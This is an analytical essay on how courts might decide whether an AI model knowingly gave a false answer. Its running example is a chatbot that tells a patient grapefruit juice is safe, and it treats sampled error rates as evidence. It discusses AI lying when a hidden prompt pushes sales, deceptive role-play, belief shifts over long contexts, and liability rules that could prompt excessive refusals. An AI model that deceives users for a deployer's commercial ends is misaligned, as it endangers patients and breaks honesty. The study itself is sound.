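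Cooney and colleagues note that a single dangerous action by an AI system may be hard to distinguish from a mistake that is unlikely to happen again, and that evidence of a harmful goal would be a better guide to whether the system will try again. In the grapefruit case, the family likewise needs evidence that something pushed the model towards the false answer.

### Comparing the disputed context with a neutral one

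An expert can look for such an influence by comparing the error rate under a neutral prompt with the rate in the disputed conversation. The runs used to measure the second rate should reproduce that conversation as closely as possible, including the service's hidden instructions, everything the patient wrote before the question, and the level of reasoning.

Let $e_0$ be the error rate under the neutral prompt and $e_1$ the error rate in the disputed context. If the context adds errors and never prevents any, a fraction $1 - e_0/e_1$ of the errors made in that context would not have happened under the neutral prompt.

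| Errors under the neutral prompt | Errors in the disputed context | Share of those errors due to the context |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | None |
| 5% | 40% | 88% |
| 40% | 40% | None |
| 40% | 60% | 33% |

Neither rate would be enough by itself. A 40 percent error rate in the disputed context looks damning if the neutral rate is 5 percent, but it looks like ordinary unreliability if the neutral rate is also 40 percent. A neutral error rate of 5 percent shows that the model usually gets the answer right, but it doesn't show whether anything in the patient's conversation made it go wrong.

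The expert still has to rule out chance. Suppose the model makes one error in 20 neutral runs and four in 20 runs in the disputed context. By Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small counts, a difference at least that large would arise about a third of the time if the context had no effect. Bowyer and colleagues consider that test too cautious for small samples and recommend estimating the two rates directly. Their method gives a 91 percent probability that the disputed context has the higher error rate, which is suggestive but leaves considerable doubt. With 5 errors in 100 neutral runs and 20 in 100 disputed runs, a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

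Miller gives a formula for planning the size of a test. For one question in two contexts, it reduces to

$$K = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \frac{e_0(1-e_0) + e_1(1-e_1)}{(e_1 - e_0)^2}$$

where $K$ is the number of runs in each context. The two constants give the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. About 20 runs in each context are enough to detect a rise in errors from 5 to 40 percent, but a rise from 5 to 15 percent takes about 140, and a rise from 5 to 10 percent about 430. The smallest figure is only a rough guide, since the formula relies on the normal approximation.

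If the expert also tries several wordings, each should be used in both contexts. Some wordings are harder than others, and comparing the contexts one wording at a time keeps that variation from obscuring the difference between the contexts. In Miller's example of comparing two models on the same questions, pairing the results this way reduces the variance by a third.

### What a difference leaves open

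Suppose the error rate is 5 percent with the neutral prompt and 40 percent with the service's own prompt, and the expert has run enough samples to rule out chance. Then something in the service's prompt causes most of the errors made with it, but those errors need not be lies.

A long, cluttered prompt may have confused the model. To test this, the expert could replace the instruction to promote juice with an equally long passage about delivery times. If the model still gives the wrong answer in 40 percent of runs, the juice instruction is not the reason.

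The instruction may instead trigger a habit. Smith and colleagues compare such cases to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting from habit. In the grapefruit case, the expert could change the patient's message to say that the shop has sold out of juice. A model that said "Yes" in order to sell juice should then say it less often. If the rate stays the same, the model is more likely to be acting from habit than trying to sell juice.

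The service's prompt might also give the model a character to play, such as a cheerful juice seller. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone, and Ren and colleagues avoided obvious role-play in their benchmark for a similar reason. One check is to take the model out of its role and ask whether its answer was true. When Ren and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, its replies matched their labels of lying or honesty in 84 percent of cases. But a model that recognises afterwards that its answer was false may not have recognised this when it gave the answer.

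Finally, the context may have changed what the model believed. If the prompt said that new research had found the juice to be safe, the model could have accepted this and answered sincerely. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that cited new evidence because of this risk. A long conversation can have a similar effect. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 55 percent of cases after it debated moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model for ten rounds. Grok 4's shifted in 27 percent of cases after it read long political texts. Both models are now out of date, and opinions on such matters are probably easier to change than beliefs about medical facts.

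Chance can also look like a change of belief. If a model answers a question correctly 60 percent of the time, and a conversation doesn't change that rate, one answer from before the conversation and one from after it will be split between right and wrong 48 percent of the time. At a rate of 95 percent, this will happen about 10 percent of the time. An expert therefore needs repeated samples from both before and after the conversation.

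Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models acted on their new positions by giving them tasks that required choosing between tools. The models' actions often changed too, but sometimes less than their words. The expert could similarly have the model order breakfast for the patient, with the service's prompt still in place. If it orders grapefruit juice, it may well now believe that the juice is safe. If it consistently avoids grapefruit while telling the patient that the juice is fine, a changed belief is a much less likely explanation.

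## How courts and other adjudicators might treat the rate

Few existing legal claims depend on what an AI knew. The family might therefore lose even if the expert showed that the model told the patient grapefruit juice was safe but avoided ordering it.

### Whose knowledge counts

Courts consider what people and companies knew, whether they trained the model, deployed it or relied on it. The *Model Penal Code* is a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have partly copied. It defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation. A model is neither, so it can't commit an offence under the Code, whatever it knew.

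An AI's own knowledge matters mainly in proposals to change the law. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, even if they are not legal persons. If an agent had a duty not to defraud, someone would have to decide what it knew. An arbitrator or a complaints board might also have to decide whether an AI lied.

A correct-answer rate can therefore be used in a dispute as evidence of what the AI knew, or as a fact the company knew about its product. The same rate often helps a party in one use and hurts it in the other. A 95 percent rate, for example, makes it easier to argue that the AI knew the answer but harder to argue that the company was careless.

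### Knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Apart from acting on purpose, the Code recognises three guilty states of mind:

- A person acts *knowingly* if they are aware that the relevant fact exists or, for a result, that their conduct is practically certain to cause it.
- A person acts *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave.
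- A person acts *negligently* if they should have been aware of such a risk, and missing it departs grossly from reasonable care. Civil negligence, which the family would more likely allege, needs only a lack of reasonable care.

The Code also relaxes the first definition. A person counts as knowing a fact if they are "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless they actually believe that it does not exist.

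Suppose an adjudicator applied these definitions to the grapefruit model and treated its rate as its degree of confidence. At 95 percent, the model would be aware of a high probability that the medicine reacts with the juice, so its "Yes" would be a knowing falsehood even though the model was not certain. At 60 percent, the result is less clear. The Code gives no figure, but few people would call a 60 percent chance a high probability.

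Recklessness fits the 60 percent case much better. A speaker who thinks a drink is probably dangerous, but tells a patient without qualification that it is safe, takes a substantial risk for no good reason. An adjudicator could find that speaker reckless without deciding whether 60 percent confidence amounts to knowledge. But a model that said "Yes" in 95 percent of runs because it believed the juice was safe would fall under the exception for actual belief.

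All this depends on treating the rate as confidence, which the evidence supports only weakly. The Code also requires the speaker to be "aware" of a probability or to "consciously" disregard a risk, and an outsider's count of replies does not show that either happened in the disputed run. Negligence avoids this difficulty because it concerns what the speaker should have noticed. If comparable models gave the warning in 99 percent of runs, the 60 percent and 95 percent models would both fall short of that standard, the second by much less.

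### What a company knows once it has measured the rate

For a company, the rate is a fact about its product, like the failure rate of a brake. If its own report put the rate of correct answers at 60 percent, the company knew that about four in ten patients who asked would get the wrong answer. A court can establish that without deciding what it means for a language model to know something.

At either rate, the company could also be practically certain that someone would receive a false answer. If a model is right 95 percent of the time and 100 patients ask, the chance that all of them get the right answer is 0.6 percent. But a firm that digs a long tunnel can be just as sure that some worker will be hurt, and courts do not usually find that it knowingly injured that worker. Kenneth Simons (2012) discusses such cases in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed*. A company that knows its error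 rate is therefore more likely to face a claim of recklessness or negligence than a claim that it knowingly caused harm, and the main issue would be whether the risk was justified.

Johnson (2011), in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing*, finds that courts tie the lawfulness of risky conduct partly to the objective probability of harm. Suppose 10,000 patients ask the AI about the juice, and one in 50 of those who get the wrong answer falls ill. If the AI answers correctly 60 percent of the time, 80 people fall ill, and at 95 percent, 10 do. If adding one sentence telling patients to ask a pharmacist would have prevented most of those illnesses, leaving it out could be unreasonable even at 95 percent.

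The best-known American ruling on a company's fault for false AI statements is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it wrongly told him that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon established that this was untrue and did not publish it. The court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds, including that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given the warnings he had seen. It also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, or that it had known the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. OpenAI's general awareness that ChatGPT makes mistakes was not enough to show such knowledge or recklessness.

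A company that had measured a 60 percent rate on the grapefruit question would be in a weaker position, because it would know that its service often gave a particular dangerous answer. *Walters* does not settle how such a case should be decided.

In Germany, a claimant can obtain an order to stop a false statement without proving fault. In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok wrongly described how the campaign group Campact was funded. The family would not need a rate to obtain this kind of order.

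A company might decide it is safer not to measure the rate. The high-probability clause addresses part of this problem, because someone who strongly suspects a fact can count as knowing it even if they refuse to check. But not every state has adopted the clause. In *State v. Nations*, a 1984 Missouri case reproduced by Open Casebook, a club owner had employed a 16-year-old dancer. Missouri's code required actual awareness of the girl's age, and the court reversed the conviction. The judges wrote that the Model Penal Code's clause "sounds more like a restatement of the definition of 'recklessly' than 'knowingly'". Delaware has adopted the clause (Delaware Code, *Knowledge of high probability*, 2025). An executive who saw repeated complaints about grapefruit and cancelled the test might therefore "know" of the fault in Delaware but not under the Missouri rule in *Nations*. The clause does not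 cover a company that never tested and had no reason for suspicion.

### How sure the adjudicator must be

A standard of proof adds another threshold. In most American civil cases, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not. Many fraud claims require "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The rate measures how often the AI gives the answer, not the probability that it knew the answer, so a 60 percent rate does not meet the civil standard of proof merely by being more than half. An adjudicator has to decide what counts as knowing, and then how strongly the evidence shows that the AI knew.

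Suppose a model counts as knowing an answer if its true rate is above 90 percent, and the adjudicator treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. After 95 correct replies in 100, the probability that the true rate is above 90 percent is about 95 percent, which should satisfy either civil standard. After 92 correct replies, it is about 69 percent, which is enough for an ordinary civil claim but probably not for one that needs clear and convincing evidence. After 60 correct replies, it is practically zero.

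Even a high probability may not be enough to hold someone liable if it rests on statistics alone. In a standard example, a bus injures someone in a town where one company runs 70 percent of the buses. Most people would not hold that company liable on the figure alone, though they might accept the word of an eyewitness who is right 70 percent of the time. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, attribute the difference to *sensitivity*. If another company's bus had caused the injury, the eyewitness would probably have said so, but the first company would still run 70 percent of the buses.

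If the grapefruit model had never learned the warning, its correct-answer rate would probably have been lower, so the rate is reasonable evidence of what the model knows in general. But the other 99 replies would look the same whether the disputed "Yes" was a lie or a slip, so as evidence about that one reply, the rate is like the company's share of the buses. Comparing the error rates under a neutral prompt and the service's own prompt gives better evidence, because the two rates would probably have been the same if the service's prompt had not influenced the model.

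Enoch and colleagues object to relying on bare statistics because it weakens people's reasons to obey the law, not because they think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. If a court would convict everyone at an event because most of them had sneaked in, a visitor would gain little by buying a ticket. This argument has less force in a case against a company, which has considerable control over its model's rate. If the company pays less when the model makes fewer errors, it has a reason to improve the model.

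### A judge who asked ten times

At least one judge has had to decide how to treat an AI's varying answers. Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, was considering the sentence of a man who had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery. The sentence was longer because the lower court had found that the robber "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom asked ChatGPT and Claude what the phrase ordinarily means, then asked Claude again. In his concurring opinion in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Deleon* (2024), he wrote that Claude's slightly different second answer "initially spooked" him.

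Newsom then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash the question ten times each, opening a new chat each time. The 30 answers varied in length and examples but consistently described some tangible force, through bodily contact or a device. He could not set the temperature in the free chat services, so a law clerk tried a paid OpenAI tool at temperature 0 and got much the same answer.

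Newsom concluded that the variation was harmless and perhaps useful. The software introduces some randomness by design, and a survey of ordinary speakers would also produce differently worded answers with a "common core". He wrote that wildly different answers would have suggested a lack of confidence. Earlier rulings, rather than the models' answers, decided the case. They bound the court to uphold the longer sentence, although Newsom thought they were wrong.

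A single answer from a model may be unreliable, but how often the model gives each answer is a fact that other people can check by asking again under the same conditions. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy therefore goes too far when it objects that if the same question yields different answers over time, the answers are "matters of subjective opinion, not empirical fact". A more serious worry is that the answers may not reflect how people use a phrase. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, warn lawyers not to simply trust what chatbots say.

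Newsom's method suits his question better than it suits the family's. People may differ about what a phrase means, so a spread of answers can be informative, but the medicine either reacts with the juice or does not. By his test, a 95–5 split on grapefruit would have a common core and a 60–40 split would not, but the 95–5 split would pass just as easily if the majority answer were false. Ten replies is also a very small sample. Even if all ten agree, the true rate could be as low as 69 percent.

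### When a model contains a text

Copyright courts face the related question of whether a model that has memorised a book or a song is itself an unlawful copy. A copy can exist without anyone believing anything, so these cases come close to testing the storage view.

For years, researchers measured memorisation with a yes-or-no test. They gave a model the start of a passage from its training data and checked whether greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, reproduced the rest exactly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that this test can miss memorised text. In one example, greedy decoding matched the original for 36 tokens, but the correct next token was only the second most likely, so the output diverged and never returned to the original text. Ordinary sampling reproduced the whole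 passage 16.2 percent of the time.

They therefore ask how many attempts it would take to extract a passage. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p_z$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p_z)^n$$

At a rate of 16.2 percent, a user would need about six attempts on average to get the output once, and 14 attempts to have at least a 90 percent chance of getting it. Hayes and colleagues set no general threshold, because a risk that is tolerable for a stock phrase might be intolerable for someone's credit card number.

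Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested how much of 200 books 14 models had memorised. They slid a window through each book, prompted the model with 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 percent, or about one attempt in 1,000. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the first few words were enough to extract nearly the whole book.

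A success rate of 0.1 percent can be strong evidence that a model has stored a long passage, because such a passage is hard to produce by luck. To reach that rate on a 50-token passage, a model has to give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87 percent. The grapefruit answer is one word with one obvious alternative, so it is easier to guess. One exact reproduction of a long passage in 1,000 attempts can therefore be stronger evidence of what a model has stored than 600 correct answers to a yes-or-no question in 1,000 attempts.

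Cooper and colleagues accept that the law may need a different threshold from science. They write that a probability above 90 percent clearly shows extraction, but that most cases are less clear, and the practical risk may be small if a user needs thousands of attempts. They add that a low probability can also understate that risk, since later work often extracted nearly exact versions of low-probability passages on the first try.

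A Munich court faced an argument much like the grapefruit dispute in November 2025. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, with web search off. The replies contained long stretches of the originals, often mixed with invented lines. According to the official text, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), OpenAI said that the outputs were inconsistent, that GEMA had tried its prompts repeatedly, and that the model held only statistical patterns. GEMA replied that the models had stored the lyrics and that the variation came from random sampling, which takes place after the model has computed its probabilities.

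The court found that the models contained the lyrics, reasoning that the songs were too long and complex for chance to explain the replies. The lyrics existed in the models only as probabilities, but it was enough that the models could generate text that recognisably reproduced them. The judges set no minimum rate, so a model that recited a song in 60 percent of runs would presumably be treated the same as one that did so in 95 percent.

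The court also considered how much the prompt had contributed. To show that a user can provoke almost any output, OpenAI had used 13 riddles to make the chatbot produce lines from two of the songs, one word at a time. The court replied that GEMA's short, open questions were not comparable. An expert could make the same distinction when choosing a neutral prompt for the grapefruit question.

LG München I observed that OpenAI had known since at least 2021 that its models memorised training data. This was a supporting point, because the court held OpenAI directly responsible regardless of what it knew. General knowledge of a fault therefore counted for more in Munich than in *Walters*, though the legal questions were different.

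An appeal against the ruling is pending before Munich's higher regional court, according to the law firm tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI*. In July 2026, the lower court ruled for GEMA again, this time against the music generator Suno, which has to pay damages, according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) points out that the court's view that a model can contain a copy contradicts a British ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI.

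The family could use the Munich reasoning to argue that a model may have stored a warning even if its replies vary. The reasoning would not help them much beyond that, because a model can contain a warning, or a song, without using it in a particular reply.

### Four ways to treat a rate

An adjudicator who has a reliable rate could use it in several ways or disregard it. The table describes a hypothetical case in which one false "Yes" harmed a patient.

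| Treatment | If the model is right 60% of the time | If it is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 90% | The AI did not know | The AI knew |
| Rebuttable presumption above 90% | The family must prove that the AI knew | The company must explain the reply |
| Culpability graded by the company's known error rate | Serious fault, perhaps recklessness | Slight fault or none |
| Liability regardless of what the AI knew | The company pays | The company pays |

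**A fixed threshold** is easy to apply, and two adjudicators with the same rate would reach the same verdict. But it would count every false reply from the 95 percent model as a knowing falsehood, although most would probably be slips. It would also clear the 60 percent model even if someone had instructed it to mislead patients.

The rule can also make a company pay more after it improves its model. Suppose the company pays 100 dollars for each innocent false reply and 1,000 dollars for each knowing one. With a model that is right 85 percent of the time, 10,000 questions produce 1,500 innocent errors and cost 150,000 dollars. If the company raises the rate to 95 percent, the model makes only 500 errors, but the rate is now above the rule's threshold, so they count as knowing and cost 500,000 dollars. The improvement would lower the company's total penalties only if the penalty for a knowing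 falsehood were less than three times the penalty for an innocent one.

The company could even escape a finding of knowledge by making the service worse. In the simple two-answer case, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers a 95 percent rate to 81 percent, which is below the threshold, but it also produces almost four times as many false replies. An adjudicator could prevent this by testing for knowledge at a setting the company did not choose, if the service allows it.

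Under **a rebuttable presumption**, the company must explain the false reply if the rate is high. If the model gives the warning in 95 percent of neutral runs, the adjudicator presumes that it knew the answer when it gave the false reply. The company can rebut this with the written reasoning from that run, or by showing that the model makes the same error just as often under a neutral prompt. At 60 percent, there is no presumption, and the family needs other evidence, such as a large difference between the service's prompt and a neutral one.

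The argument for shifting the burden is that the company holds most of the evidence. GEMA asked the Munich court for a similar inference because everything technical happened inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI answered that experience supported no such general rule. The court was able to decide from the replies themselves. Evidence can also disappear, as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025, during the dispute.

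Mistakes under this treatment do less harm than under a fixed threshold, because a company with an innocent explanation has a chance to give it. The treatment also encourages companies to keep logs and old model versions. Refusing to measure the rate would not help them much, since the family's expert can ask the service the question 100 times. The main danger is that a small business using another company's model may be unable to obtain the records that would clear it, so the presumption should fall on whoever controls those records.

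**Graded culpability** avoids a sudden jump in the penalty at 90 percent. The *Model Penal Code* grades some offences by whether the offender acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. An adjudicator could similarly increase the penalty gradually, but would have to choose which measure to base it on.

If the penalty for each false reply rises with the AI's correct-answer rate, on the theory that a more reliable AI was more likely to know better, the incentives go wrong for poor models. With a rate of $r$, a share $1-r$ of replies are false, so the total penalty is proportional to

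$$r(1-r)$$

For 10,000 questions, this comes to 475 units at a rate of 95 percent and 2,400 at 60 percent, but only 900 at 10 percent. A company would pay more after improving a terrible model to a mediocre one. If the penalty for each false reply rises with the error rate instead, the total is proportional to $(1-r)^2$. That comes to 25 units at 95 percent, 1,600 at 60 percent and 8,100 at 10 percent, so every improvement lowers the total. Scaling the penalty to the company's carelessness therefore works much better than scaling it to the AI's knowledge.

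If a company's fault depends on whether it knew the error rate, a company that tests its model and finds a 40 percent error rate looks reckless, while a competitor that never tested looks negligent at worst. An adjudicator could correct this disparity by judging each company by the error rate a reasonable test would have found, and by being more lenient with a company that finds a fault and promptly fixes it.

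Lowering the temperature is harder to judge. It could raise the 60 percent rate to 88 percent and give patients fewer false answers, even though the model would have learned nothing. But where the model usually gives the same wrong answer, a lower temperature would make that answer even more common. A company should get credit for a lower temperature only if it has checked the effect on dangerous questions and uses that setting in the service, so a rate measured at temperature 0 is no defence for a service that runs at 1.

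**Liability regardless of what the AI knew** removes the need to decide whether it knew the answer. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues propose holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness instead of honesty, partly because it is usually easier to check whether a statement is true than to find out what an AI believes. They focus on "negligent falsehoods", which are false statements that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

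By that standard, a 95 percent rate counts against the company, because it suggests the error was easy to prevent. If the service drew five answers and gave the patient the majority answer, a model that is right 95 percent of the time would be wrong in about 12 of 10,000 cases instead of 500. At 60 percent, the same precaution would reduce errors only from 40 percent to 32 percent, so a careful company would make the model refer the patient to a pharmacist.

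A stricter rule would make the company pay for the harm even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The European Union has moved partly in this direction with its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, and gives member states until 9 December 2026 to apply it. Under such rules, a claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. It is uncertain whether a false sentence counts as a defect. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held under the earlier directive that a wrong health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. A company might argue that its chatbot's answers are information of the same kind.

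Strict liability gives companies the best reasons to measure the rate. A company that pays for every harmful error gains nothing by not knowing how often its model errs, and would lower the temperature only where this made dangerous answers rarer. The likely drawback is too many refusals. If a wrong answer costs the company ten times what a correct one earns it, and refusing costs it nothing, the 95 percent model should answer and the 60 percent model should refuse, which seems about right for medicines. But most of the value of a good answer goes to the patient rather than the company. If a wrong answer cost the company a hundred times what it earned from a correct one, even the 95 percent model would refuse, and many patients would lose useful advice. Someone also has to decide what is true, and Evans and colleagues warn that a body with that power could use it for censorship.

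For the illness itself, this treatment serves the family best, because they would not have to prove anything about the model's beliefs. It would not establish whether the AI lied. If they also want a finding on that, a rebuttable presumption is more suitable than a fixed threshold, because the company would have to produce evidence about the reply the patient actually received.
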